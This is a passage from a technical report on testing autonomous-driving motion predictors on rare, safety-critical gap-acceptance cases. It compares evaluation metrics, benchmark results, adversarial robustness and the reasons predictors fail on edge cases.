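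The moment of prediction also affects which cases are tested. Schumann and colleagues tested forecasts when the gap opened, when it had shrunk to a fixed size, and at the critical time. By the critical time, every driver who accepted the gap early has already gone. The roundabout data had 33 critically accepted gaps and 913 rejected ones. The lane-change data had no critically accepted gaps, so the benchmark could not produce a score for lane changes at the critical time.

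Timing can also distort comparisons between models. The left-turn recordings had no data from before the gap opened, so a forecast based on ten past positions had to come later than one based on two. The longer input appeared to help, but part of the benefit may have come from the waiting car having more time to start moving before the forecast. A fair test would fix the moment of prediction and vary only the number of past positions.

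### What accuracy and averages hide

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, rewards a model for predicting the more common outcome. Among the roundabout gaps at the critical time, a model that always predicts "the driver will wait" would be right in 913 of 946 cases, or 96.5%, but would miss every driver who pulled out. Trained models can also gain accuracy this way, though less obviously. In the lane-change data, Schumann and colleagues found higher accuracy on the version with many more rejected gaps, and attributed this to models exploiting the imbalance.

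minADE and minFDE ignore the best path's probability and everything wrong with the other paths. Chen and colleagues show two forecasts with the same minFDE, one of which includes paths into lanes that the vehicle could not sensibly use. At the junction, such paths could make the planner brake for a turn that isn't possible.

The (1 − p)² penalty in Brier-minFDE barely changes across the low probabilities that matter for deciding whether to brake. If a model gives the turning path a probability of 0.05% when the correct figure is 0.5%, the penalty is only 0.009 higher, equivalent to nine millimetres of position error.

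Chen and colleagues propose checking every path for plausibility. A path passes if it stays on the drivable area, points roughly along the lane, and keeps its acceleration between −2 and 1.47 m/s². This catches nonsensical paths, but it measures how normal a path is, and edge cases are abnormal. The waiting car from the earlier example, which pulled away at 2 m/s², would fail, as would a driver braking hard to avoid a collision. A predictor would lose points for correctly forecasting either one.

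Averaging over cases causes the biggest problem, because rare cases barely affect the mean. Suppose a model is off by 10 metres on the most dangerous 0.1% of encounters, and an engineer manages to halve that error. The overall average improves by

0.001 × 5 m = 0.005 m

Many comparisons don't report average error precisely enough to show a difference of half a centimetre. In Chen and colleagues' results, for example, two of the five models have the same average error to the nearest centimetre. An engineer could also lower the average by that much by making every forecast of cars in steady traffic very slightly better, with no benefit to safety.

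A model with a lower average error on a relevant set of encounters may still fail to reproduce some human behaviour. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond RMSE*, examined three predictors on recordings from two American motorways. They defined several human behaviours mathematically, measured how often each occurred in the recordings, and looked for it in the predictions. One was the courtesy lane change, in which a driver on the motorway moves over to let someone in from the slip road. All three models reproduced the tendency for the car clearly ahead to merge first, but they had trouble, to varying degrees, with courtesy lane changes and with the distance human drivers keep when changing lanes.

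The same method works for the junction. The tester groups the recorded gaps by size, calculates what share the drivers accepted in each group, and compares it with the share in the predictions. If human drivers accept one in twenty 3-second gaps and the predicted drivers accept none, the model fails to predict the behaviour that the planner most needs to allow for, whatever its displacement error. This comparison doesn't require selecting cases by outcome.

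### AUC and calibration error

For a yes-or-no question such as whether the driver will go, the AUC avoids the problem with accuracy. With n_A accepted and n_R rejected gaps,

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / (n_A × n_R)

Each pair has one accepted gap and one rejected gap, and it is in the right order if the accepted gap has the higher score. Random scores put half the pairs in the right order, so chance is 0.5 however unbalanced the data are. The model that always predicts waiting also gets 0.5, because it gives every gap the same score and each tied pair counts as half.

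The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If an engineer divides all of a model's probabilities by 100, the AUC stays the same, but a planner that brakes above 0.1% will hold its speed in many encounters where it should stop. The AUC can also be high when a model fails badly on a single case. If a model ranks 73 of 74 accepted gaps above every rejected gap and the last one below all of them, it completely misses one driver in 74 but still has an AUC of 73/74, or 0.986.

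Calibration error measures what the AUC leaves out. The tester sorts the N forecasts into groups with similar predicted probabilities and compares the average prediction in each group with what happened:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average prediction in group b − share of drivers in group b who went|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in group b. A value of 0.1 means that the probabilities are off by ten percentage points on average.

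There is no single chance level for this score. If a share q of all drivers goes, a model that draws its probabilities evenly at random between 0 and 1 has an expected calibration error of about

(q² + (1 − q)²) / 2

which is 0.25 when half the drivers go and 0.47 at the roundabouts' critical time, when 3.5% do. Yet a model that outputs 3.5% for every driver there has a calibration error of zero while telling the planner nothing about any particular car. The AUC exposes this second model, so the two scores belong together.

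Small groups inflate the error. In a group of 20 forecasts of around 50%, chance alone produces a deviation of about nine percentage points on average, even if the model is perfect. Groups are also often ten percentage points wide, which puts every forecast from 0 to 10% in one group, including all those near the braking threshold. It is more useful to take, for example, 10,000 encounters in which the model's probability was below 0.1% and count the drivers who went, which should be no more than about ten.

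Calibration error is meaningless on cases chosen by outcome. In the example with 20% and 80%, the best possible model is perfectly calibrated on all 2,000 gaps. On the surprising gaps, it predicted 20% where everyone went and 80% where no one did, so its calibration error is 0.8.

### A score that allows no misses

TNR-PR, the benchmark's score for the critical time, is the share of rejected gaps that the model scores below a threshold. The tester sets the threshold at the lowest score the model gave to an accepted gap, so that every accepted gap counts as recognised. Suppose three accepted gaps have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and five rejected gaps have 0.7, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The threshold is 0.2, three of the five rejected gaps lie below it, and TNR-PR is 0.6. The planner then avoids three of five needless stops without missing anyone who accepts a gap.

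Its chance level is much lower than 0.5 and depends on the number of accepted gaps. Take one rejected gap and n accepted ones, all with random scores. Each of these n + 1 scores is equally likely to be the lowest. The rejected gap falls below the threshold only if its own score is the lowest, so

chance level of TNR-PR = 1 / (n + 1)

A fifth of the benchmark's critical accepted gaps is about 7 at the roundabouts and 74 in the left turns. If the test sets held those numbers, the chance-level TNR-PR would be about 0.125 for roundabouts and 0.013 for left turns. A TNR-PR of 0.05 would then be worse than chance at the roundabouts and nearly four times chance at the left turns. Both chance levels and their derivation are original to this report. The test-set counts are less certain for the extreme version, because Schumann and colleagues specify a stratified split only for the random one.

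With only 7 accepted gaps, luck strongly affects the TNR-PR. A model with random scores would reach a TNR-PR above 0.3 about once in twelve attempts, because all seven accepted gaps would have to score above 0.3, and the probability of that is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08.

A single odd case can reduce a model's TNR-PR to 0. This happened to the model that missed one driver in 74. Its AUC was 0.986, but it gave the missed driver a lower score than every rejected gap. The driver may have been reckless, the tracking may have failed, or the label may be wrong. The driver may also have started to move just after the critical time, in which case no predictor could have singled them out.

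Some of this severity is appropriate in a safety test, because that one driver could have caused a crash. But it makes TNR-PR hard to compare between datasets, because each additional accepted gap can only lower the threshold or leave it unchanged. The same model therefore tends to score worse on a larger test set.

The "perfect" in TNR-PR's name also applies only to the drivers in the test set, because the tester chose the threshold after seeing what they did. Schumann and colleagues describe the score as the likelihood of preventing needless braking "while guaranteeing safe interactions", but with the same threshold the model may miss other drivers. A planner needs a threshold fixed in advance, so a more realistic test would choose it using one set of recordings, then count missed drivers and needless stops in another.

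### How many cases are enough

A test with no misses doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If a model misses a share m of the drivers who go, the probability of no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when m is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With no misses in 300 critical cases, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

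If a model missed none of the estimated 74 accepted gaps in one of the benchmark's test sets, that would only show that its miss rate is below 4%. For a test set with an estimated 7 gaps, the upper limit would be 35%. One miss in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The test cases have to be independent. Three hundred turns by 20 people in a simulator provide less evidence than 300 turns by 300 people, because a driver whose habits cause prediction errors will cause them repeatedly. The cases also have to be a fair sample of drivers who pull out late. The tester can select cases by outcome, since the miss rate covers only drivers who pulled out, but must not keep only the strangest cases or drop those that were hard to track.

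In the earlier example of a manufacturer's safety calculation, the predictor could miss at most 0.5% of the drivers who pull out after the critical time. To show that it meets this limit, the manufacturer needs to test it on about 600 such drivers without a miss. At the example's invented rate of one such driver every 50 hours, this takes 30,000 hours of driving, or a month for a fleet of 100 cars that each drive ten hours a day. If the weaker backup cuts the permitted miss rate to 0.05%, the same fleet needs about ten months, or longer if the predictor misses even one driver.

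## What tests on edge cases have found

The manufacturer in the last example needed to test its predictor on about 600 drivers who pull out after the critical time. The 2023 benchmark had far fewer, so it cannot show that a predictor misses fewer than one in 200 of these drivers. It does show roughly how well six models distinguished drivers who went from drivers who waited, and how much worse the models did when drivers behaved unexpectedly.

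### Six models and three kinds of gap

The benchmark's two trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, differ greatly in size, since AgentFormer has ten times as many trainable parameters. The four accept/reject models, which output only the probability of acceptance, work in different ways:

- Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
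- A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees.
- A deep belief network is an early kind of deep neural network.
- The metaheuristic model combines the other five models.

Schumann and colleagues took the lane changes from highD and the roundabouts from rounD, two datasets of German traffic filmed by drones. The left turns came from L-GAP, a driving-simulator experiment. In the lane-change cases, the target vehicle may move left into a faster lane where the ego vehicle is driving.

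Many highD drivers counted as rejecting a gap may never have wanted to change lanes. The benchmark therefore also has a restricted version of highD, which keeps a rejected gap only if the driver seems to have considered it, because they either changed lanes after the ego vehicle had passed or braked behind the vehicle in front instead.

| Setting | Accepted / rejected when the gap opens | Median time left | Accepted / rejected at the critical time | Median time left |
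|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, full | 1,406 / 7,026 | 8.9 s | 0 / 7,025 | 0.8 s |
| Lane changes, restricted | 1,406 / 1,001 | 12.9 s | 0 / 1,000 | 0.7 s |
| Roundabouts | 662 / 917 | 2.5 s | 33 / 913 | 1.0 s |
| Left turns | 703 / 724 | 4.6 s | 369 / 723 | 2.3 s |

Schumann and colleagues tested every model with two and with ten past positions, on both the random and the extreme split. They calculated the AUC for forecasts made when the gap opened and when it had shrunk to a fixed size, which gives 32 comparisons between models. For forecasts made at the critical time, they used TNR-PR. This gives eight comparisons, all from roundabouts and left turns, because no lane change was critical.

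### How the six models did

The models did worse on the extreme split than on the random one. Performance dropped most at the critical time, when Schumann and colleagues found that "no model could substantially outperform a random predictor on both datasets". Some model may still have clearly beaten chance on one of the two.

For the left turns, the chance level of TNR-PR calculated earlier was about 0.013. A planner using a model near that level, with the threshold low enough to catch every driver who turned, would also have braked for almost every driver who waited, and the forecast would have saved it almost no time. But a single unusual driver can make TNR-PR this low, so the result doesn't prove that the models' forecasts were useless for the other drivers.

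Logistic regression, the simplest of the six accept/reject models, had the best AUC in 18 of the 32 comparisons. It came first in all 16 comparisons on random splits but in only two of the 16 on extreme splits. Part of the reason is probably the selection by outcome, which puts a model that relies on gap size at a disadvantage. Logistic regression also had the best TNR-PR in five of eight comparisons. At least one of those five must have been on an extreme split, where ranking first means little because no model was far above chance.

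Among the trajectory predictors, too, the larger model did worse. Trajectron++ consistently beat AgentFormer, although AgentFormer had done better on pedestrian benchmarks. Schumann and colleagues suspect that AgentFormer overfitted, memorising details of the few training examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. This seems likely, because the recordings held 946 roundabout gaps and 1,092 left turns by the critical time, and each model had fewer than 900 examples to learn from.

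In the lane-change data, an accept/reject model had the best AUC in all 16 comparisons. At roundabouts and in left turns, accept/reject models and trajectory predictors did about equally well. The lane-change forecasts had to look about ten seconds ahead and the others less than four. This may explain the difference, because errors in a predicted path build up over time. Schumann and colleagues also combined the two kinds of model, using an accept/reject probability to choose among a trajectory predictor's paths. The benefit was mostly negligible, apart from somewhat smaller displacement errors at roundabouts and in left turns.

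Prediction generally seems to have been easier over short horizons. Roundabouts, where the gaps were shortest, had the best AUC in 30 of 48 cases. When the same model was tested at two prediction times, it did better with less time left in 59 of 96 cases. This is weak evidence, because chance would give about 48 and the 96 cases share recordings and models. The pattern is what one would expect at the junction, where a driver who will decide in four seconds may not yet show any sign of the decision.

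The 2023 paper shows these scores in charts and gives the numbers only in supplementary tables, so its text does not quantify "slightly better than random".

A one-page summary from the following year, Schumann, Kober and Zgonnikov (2024), in *Extended Abstract*, states the finding more weakly. It reports that both kinds of model "consistently showed a significant decrease in performance" on the most safety-critical cases. A model whose AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.80 would show such a decrease but still do far better than chance. The summary reports no tests of newer models.

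### Newer models at the same roundabouts

In the 2025 STEP experiments, Schumann and colleagues tested Wayformer and three joint predictors, ADAPT, FJMP and AutoBot. They trained one version of each model on Argoverse 2 and another on rounD, then tested both on a random subset of rounD. The errors in the table are the average displacement errors of the best of six predicted paths.

| Model | Error, trained on Argoverse 2 | Error, trained on rounD | AUC, trained on Argoverse 2 | AUC, trained on rounD | Calibration error, trained on Argoverse 2 | Calibration error, trained on rounD |
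|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 3.06 m | 1.74 m | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| FJMP | 5.81 m | 2.02 m | 0.966 | 0.990 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| AutoBot | 5.00 m | 1.65 m | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Wayformer | 3.21 m | 1.36 m | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Models trained without data from German roundabouts had roughly two to three times the position error of models trained with it. A little fine-tuning removed most of the extra error. When Schumann and colleagues fine-tuned the Argoverse 2 versions on a small part of rounD, with a twentieth of the usual training passes, Wayformer's error fell to 1.27 metres, which was lower than that of the version trained on rounD alone.

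The AUC barely changed with the move. A model can be several metres wrong about where a car will be and still rank drivers who go as more likely to go than drivers who yield. FJMP is the clearest example. Among the versions trained on rounD, it had the largest displacement error, but it also had the lowest calibration error and shared the highest AUC. Choosing the model with the smallest displacement error would have meant picking Wayformer, which had the lowest AUC and the worst calibration of the four.

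A model can have a calibration error of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.97 at the same time. Suppose half the drivers at a roundabout go and half yield, and a model gives those who go a 2% probability of going and those who yield 1%. It ranks the drivers perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but its probabilities are off by about 50 percentage points on average because they are 98 points too low for every driver who goes. A model that outputs 99% for the drivers who go and 98% for those who yield has the same two scores. The calibration error therefore doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low. The first model would lead a planner to underestimate the danger at every roundabout, and the second would make it stop for everyone.

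Six of the twelve calibration errors, counting the fine-tuned versions, are 0.499 or 0.500, and these six come from three different models. This suggests that the method of turning paths into probabilities may cause part of the error. If so, an engineer could probably correct much of it by using separate recordings to rescale the outputs, which are already in the right order.

### Whether the high AUCs contradict the 2023 result

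The AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 come from the same recordings as the 2023 roundabout results, but from random gaps instead of the most surprising ones. Schumann and colleagues also did not report TNR-PR. STEP can split data by safety criticality, but they did not use that option in these experiments. So there is no direct evidence of how Wayformer or ADAPT would do on the extreme split.

The AUC still allows an indirect estimate. In the 2023 roundabout data, 33 of the 662 accepted gaps were critical, which is about 5%. Suppose a model ranks the other 95% of accepted gaps perfectly and only guesses on the critical ones. Then

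AUC = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

Given their scores, Wayformer and the Argoverse 2 version of AutoBot could be doing no better than random guessing on the drivers who could cause a crash.

The best scores are not. To reach 0.990, as ADAPT and FJMP did after training on rounD, a model needs an AUC of at least 0.80 on the critical gaps, even if it ranks all the others perfectly:

0.990 = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.80

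This calculation assumes that the random subset contained the usual share of critically accepted gaps. There can't have been many in the subset, since the whole collection has only 33. The drivers in critical gaps are also not quite the same group as the most surprising drivers. The calculation is a reason to doubt that every current model is near chance on dangerous gaps, but it can't replace testing the models on those gaps.

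### Small changes to the recorded motion

Schumann and colleagues also tested the models with adversarial attacks, which calculate the small change to a vehicle's recorded motion that makes a given model's forecast as wrong as possible. They limited the change to 0.25 metres (about the width of a tyre), 0.5 metres or 1 metre.

For the versions trained on rounD, the results differ enormously:

| Model | Unaltered motion | Own attack, limit 0.25 m | Own attack, limit 1 m |
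|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 2.32 m |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m |
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 10.18 m | 10.23 m |

Schumann and colleagues could not calculate attacks against the FJMP model for technical reasons, but attacks designed for the other models raised its error from 2.0 to about 12.6 metres. They conclude that an attacker would not need to know which model a vehicle uses.

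AutoBot's errors, though, barely changed with the attack. It was tested against nine attacks, three sizes designed for each of three models, and all nine errors were within about two centimetres of one another. That is hard to explain if the calculated changes cause the errors, because an attack four times as large should do more damage, as it did to ADAPT. The procedure also smooths the altered tracks to keep curves and accelerations realistic, and AutoBot, Wayformer and FJMP may predict poorly from smoothed input. A control test with smoothing and no attack would show whether smoothing is the cause. Either explanation would worry an engineer, because a vehicle's tracking software also smooths positions.

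Training on more varied data helped somewhat. Under the same attacks, the error of the Wayformer version trained on Argoverse 2 rose from 3.2 to about 8.2 metres. This was still smaller than the error of the version trained on rounD, although the Argoverse 2 version had the larger error in ordinary use.

Adversarial changes are worst cases, chosen to exploit a model's weak points, so these figures don't measure how often a predictor would fail on the road. They show that a predictor with low error on clean recordings can still make large errors on nearly identical ones.

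### Luck in training

Two more STEP experiments are relevant to how much to trust a ranking of models. In the first, Schumann and colleagues trained each model nine times on Argoverse 2, each time with a different ninth of the data as the test set. Wayformer's scores hardly varied, but AutoBot's varied widely, and FJMP scored better than Wayformer on joint forecasts in some runs and worse in others. Most papers report a single training run, which can therefore rank the wrong model first. The test sets in the 2023 benchmark were far smaller, so chance probably affected its results more.

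The second experiment varied the length of the observed past while the models predicted the same six seconds. In the 2023 benchmark, a longer past had seemed to help, but the forecasts based on it sometimes also came later. Without that distortion, a longer past helped some models and hurt others. At two positions per second, lengthening the past from 1.5 to 4.5 seconds lowered Wayformer's average error from 0.89 to 0.83 metres but raised AutoBot's from 1.31 to 1.93. Sampling the motion ten times a second instead of four made most of the longer-input results worse. This is fairly good news for a planner, because a car that has just come into view isn't necessarily much harder to predict.

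### Which car goes first

In the Delft gap tests, the ego vehicle always has the right of way and the model predicts one other driver. At real junctions, pairs of drivers also settle between themselves who goes first. *Mode Collapse Happens*, a master's thesis from Delft (Hugenholtz, 2024), tests whether predictors get that order right. "Mode collapse" is a model's failure to include a distinct possible future in its forecasts. A model has collapsed for the waiting car if all the paths it predicts show the car waiting although it could still turn.

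The recordings came from nuScenes, a widely used collection of traffic scenes. Hugenholtz took 16,756 pairs of vehicles that appeared together and kept those that started on separate paths, later shared part of a path and reached the shared part within six seconds of each other. Only 351 pairs (2.1%) met these conditions, and 41 of them were in the data reserved for testing.

He determined which car went first by tracking the direction from one car to the other, which rotates one way if car A passes ahead of car B and the other way if B passes ahead of A. At each half-second step, he simulated both orders, with one car accelerating and the other braking at no more than 1.47 m/s². He stopped scoring when only one order remained possible without a collision. This deadline resembles the critical time, but it comes earlier than it would if the simulated cars could brake harder.

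He selected pairs of cars whose paths met, regardless of which went first. A coin toss is therefore a fair baseline, and a model doesn't lose points just for expecting the usual order.

| Model | Most likely forecast has the right order | Some forecast has the right order | A possible order is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, five joint forecasts | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| Constant velocity, one forecast | 81% | 81% | 100% |
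| Oracle, five joint forecasts | 86% | 100% | 19% |

The percentages are shares of half-second time steps. The oracle is an artificial reference model that knows each car's path in advance but not its speed. The results for a fourth model, the Categorical Traffic Transformer, did not match those its developers published, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it predicts.

AgentFormer did better than chance but worse than constant-velocity extrapolation. It had the right order from the first scored step to the last for 23 of the 41 pairs, while extrapolation did for 32. The car that is already faster or closer usually goes first, and extrapolation captures that without any learning. But extrapolation cannot show that the cars might go in the other order. AgentFormer's five forecasts were useful for this because they included the right order more often.

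The 70% in the last column is less serious than it sounds, because Hugenholtz counts every physically possible order that the forecasts leave out, even one that hardly any driver would choose. He accepts that leaving out an unlikely order is not a problem in itself. Five joint forecasts also can't cover every combination in a crowded scene, but the oracle left out far fewer orders with the same number of forecasts.

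The pairs that AgentFormer got wrong at the last scored moment matter most. The reported percentages imply that there were four among the 41 pairs. In two of the four, none of the five forecasts contained the real order, so even a planner that considered all five would have had no warning. With so few pairs, the true share of wrong orders could be anywhere from about 3% to 23%. Even 3% is several times the 0.5% that the manufacturer in the earlier example could allow, although a wrong order here wouldn't necessarily cause a crash.

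The forecasts also sometimes switched back and forth. For one pair, AgentFormer's most likely forecast had the right order for six steps, the wrong order for two, and the right order again for the last three. A planner following it would have changed its plan twice within a few seconds. Repeated changes like these occurred in about 7% of pairs.

*Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reaches the same conclusion. Predictions improve as the cars approach each other, but some models still predict the wrong order just before the actual order becomes inevitable.

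### The hardest few per cent of cases

Other researchers study edge cases as part of the long tail, the many kinds of motion that each occur rarely in the data. They usually compare models on the few per cent of cases with the largest errors. *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a predictor for such cases, called SAML. It calculates how unusual a road user's motion is from factors such as changes of speed, the curvature of the path and how fast neighbouring vehicles are closing in. It uses the result to guide the model towards stored examples of rare patterns.

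Rao and colleagues report "substantial gains" over other models on the worst 1 to 5% of cases in nuScenes and two sets of motorway recordings. A relative gain can't show that a predictor is good enough for a planner to rely on. If the error on a turning car falls from ten metres to seven, the forecast may still put the car in the wrong lane.

Their results on all nuScenes cases also roughly show how much predictors have improved over the two in the 2023 benchmark. All errors are in metres, and the forecasts cover six seconds.

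| Model | Year | Average error, best of five paths | End-point error, best of five | End-point error, single path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2020 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 9.52 |
| AgentFormer | 2021 | 1.59 | 3.14 | 6.45 |
| AutoBot | 2022 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 8.19 |
| SAML | 2025 | 1.18 | 2.34 | 6.33 |

From AgentFormer to SAML, the end-point error of the best of five predicted paths fell by a quarter, but the error of the single predicted path fell by only 12 centimetres, or 2%. Newer models are better at including the actual path among their predictions, but hardly better at identifying it. At the junction, the planner needs both a predicted path on which the waiting car turns and a reliable estimate of how likely that path is.

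AgentFormer beats Trajectron++ in every column of this table, but Trajectron++ won consistently in the 2023 benchmark, possibly because the training sets there were smaller. The ranking by displacement error on a large dataset did not predict the ranking on gap acceptance.

Rao and colleagues report that on highD, the source of the lane changes in the 2023 benchmark, the position error five seconds ahead fell from 2.44 metres for a 2021 model to 0.33 metres for SAML. But highD contained no critically accepted gap in the 2023 analysis, because drivers changed lanes only with large safety margins. Even the hardest 1% of highD may therefore consist of cars that are hard to predict but pose little danger. Errors on them don't measure how well a model predicts a driver who cuts in too closely.

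The five-second average also hides how the models compare at different points in the forecast. SAML was more accurate than CITF, its closest competitor, from three seconds onwards, but in the first two seconds CITF was more accurate on both motorway datasets, by three to nine centimetres. Although this difference is small, the critical time at the junction comes 2.3 seconds before arrival, so the planner's last safe decision depends mainly on the part of the forecast where SAML had no advantage.

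### How far "slightly better than random" applies

The tests differ in how recent the models are, whether the forecast comes at the last useful moment, and whether the score has a chance level. All three differences matter for the 2023 claim.

| Test | Newest model with usable results | Forecast at the last useful moment? | Result compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 benchmark, extreme split | AgentFormer (2021) | Yes, for TNR-PR | No model clearly above chance on both datasets |
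| STEP, random roundabout gaps | ADAPT and FJMP (2023) | Not reported | AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, where chance is 0.5 |
| Order of two cars, nuScenes | AgentFormer (2021) | Yes, assuming gentle braking | 74% right, where chance is 50% |
| Long-tail errors | SAML (2025) | No | No chance level, since the score is a distance |

The phrase describes the first row fairly well. It applies to six models from 2021 or earlier, each trained on a small number of gaps that excluded the most surprising decisions, then tested on those decisions. Some of the poor performance comes from this design.

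In the second and third rows, predictors clearly beat chance but don't always beat a trivial model. ADAPT and FJMP almost perfectly distinguished drivers who went from those who yielded at ordinary roundabout gaps, and AgentFormer got the order of two cars right three times in four. Constant-velocity extrapolation is therefore a more useful reference on ordinary traffic than a coin toss, which is too easy to beat.

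None of the four rows covers a recent model forecasting surprising decisions at the critical time, which is what the planner at the junction depends on. The 2023 benchmark also leaves out pedestrians. Their decision to step into the road is gap acceptance too, and they can change their minds much faster than a car can move.

A first version of the missing test for roundabouts would need no new recordings. STEP already includes rounD, all four of the newer models and a split by safety criticality, so a tester could run the models at the critical time and report the drivers each one missed at a threshold fixed in advance. There are only 33 critically accepted gaps, though, so even a model that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of up to about 9%.

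## Why predictors fail on edge cases, and how to tell the causes apart

Suppose that at the critical time a predictor gives the waiting car a 0.5% chance of pulling out, and the car pulls out. The training data may have contained too few drivers like this one. The model may have based its forecast on a row of parked cars that was irrelevant to the driver's decision. Or the driver may have looked, up to that moment, exactly like someone who was going to wait. More recordings could supply the missing examples, but they would not help predict a driver who gives no sign of pulling out.

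### Rarity

Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of recorded encounters and calculates the gradient, which is how much the average error would change with a slight change in each parameter. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the error. If one encounter in a million is critical and a batch holds 1,000 encounters, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no critical encounter.

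Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, turned this into a theorem. They divide the training data into critical events, which make up a share ρ, and normal events. They assume that the normal events' contributions to the gradient cancel out, so that ignoring them removes noise without changing the expected gradient. If critical and normal events also contribute equally strongly on average (measured by the square), then

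gradient variance, all events ≥ (1/ρ) × gradient variance, critical events only

When ρ is one in a million, the ordinary gradient is at least a million times as noisy. The useful part of the gradient also shrinks in proportion to ρ. Under these assumptions, the number of examples needed to distinguish the useful part from the noise grows as 1/ρ², so a behaviour that is half as common needs four times as much data.

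The cancelling assumption fits one of Liu and Feng's own problems, training simulated cars to provoke crashes in tests. It fits prediction less well, because a predictor learns a great deal from ordinary traffic, including that few drivers turn across a 3-second gap. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice.

Rarity also doesn't consistently push a predicted probability up or down. A common training loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Its average is lowest when the model outputs the true frequency, however small that is. If one driver in 1,000 turns, 100,000 recorded drivers will include about 100 turns, enough to estimate the frequency to within roughly 20%. But drivers behave differently in rain, at night or behind a bus, and if those 100 turns are spread over a hundred kinds of situation, each kind has only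 one example on average. Liu and Feng therefore blame the combination of rare events and a huge number of variables, not rarity alone.

They add that standard methods for rebalancing data usually cope with imbalances below 1,000 to 1, while those in driving often exceed a million to 1. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) say that existing methods usually either raise too many alarms or overlook critical events. Collecting only crashes would not be enough either. In an earlier version of their argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that a system learning to avoid crashes also needs near misses, which show what successful avoidance looks like.

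To test whether a model fails on edge cases because they are rare in its training data, an engineer can train it separately on a tenth, half and all of the data, and plot each version's error on the same set of rare cases. If the error is still falling when all the data is used, more data should help.

### Extrapolation

A model trained on gaps of 3 to 8 seconds will still output a probability for a 1-second gap, but no training example tested that output. Logistic regression continues its trend and rates the shorter gap as less acceptable, while a large network may output almost any probability.

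LongComp's larger drop in accuracy on unfamiliar contexts is evidence of this. So is an experiment in *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), which rotated each road user's last recorded heading by 90 degrees. The learned models then did much worse than constant-velocity extrapolation, which doesn't use the heading. After training on similarly rotated data, the two most advanced models were almost as accurate as before. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that this training protects a model only against the disturbances its engineers thought of.

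Geography can have the same effect. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen et al., 2024) notes that recordings from the United States, Western Europe and East Asia dominate the available data, which biases systems towards conditions there.

The test is to add a few examples from the unfamiliar situation. In the STEP experiments, brief fine-tuning on a small part of the roundabout data removed most of the extra position error. Such a quick recovery suggests the model had the general skill and lacked only the local examples.

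### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a correlation that improves predictions on the training data but has no causal connection with the outcome. Suppose that at one recorded junction a stopped bus often blocks the view, so drivers there tend to wait. A model may learn to predict waiting whenever it detects a stopped bus. At another junction, where the bus doesn't block the view, the model will then underestimate the chance that a driver turns.

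Roelofs, Sun and colleagues looked for shortcuts by deleting irrelevant road users (*Causal Agents*, 2022). Five people reviewed each scene in Waymo's validation data and marked every road user that could influence the vehicle recording the scene. Road users marked by at least one reviewer counted as relevant, and on average these made up 13% of the total. Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the others, including most parked cars, and had three kinds of model predict the recording vehicle's path again.

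Wayformer's average minADE rose by only about 3%, from 0.393 to 0.406 metres, because increases in some scenes were mostly offset by decreases in others. Ignoring direction, the error in a typical scene changed by 0.101 metres, or 26% of the original error. Across the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%, and in a few scenes the error changed by several metres.

| What Roelofs and colleagues deleted | Average change in error, either direction | Share of MultiPath++ forecasts that improved |
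|---|---|---|
| All relevant road users | 0.145 m | 42.7% |
| All irrelevant road users | 0.131 m | 43.0% |
| As many irrelevant users as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m | 49.6% |
| All stationary road users | 0.089 m | 51.0% |

The third row is reassuring because the models respond much more strongly to deleting relevant road users than to deleting the same number of irrelevant ones. The improvements in the last column are less alarming than they look. They are mostly evidence of instability, because a forecast that shifts slightly at random will move closer to the true path about half the time.

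Roelofs and colleagues offer four possible explanations and some support for each. Models that overfitted more were more sensitive to the deletions, which suggests they had learned shortcuts. Some forecasts left the road once the other cars had gone, as if the model had been using parked cars instead of the map to find the road. Near-empty scenes may also be rare in training, in which case the deletions partly test extrapolation. A deletion can also change which manoeuvres the model includes among its six paths. An engineer can separate shortcuts from extrapolation by deleting one irrelevant car at a time, so that the scene still looks ordinary.

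*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for individual road users. It used Shapley values, which measure how much a forecast improves when one road user is added, averaged over the possible orders of adding them all. In the nuScenes recordings, a few road users improved the QEANet model's forecasts and many made them worse. The two effects almost cancelled out, so the forecasts were only slightly better than those made without any other road users.

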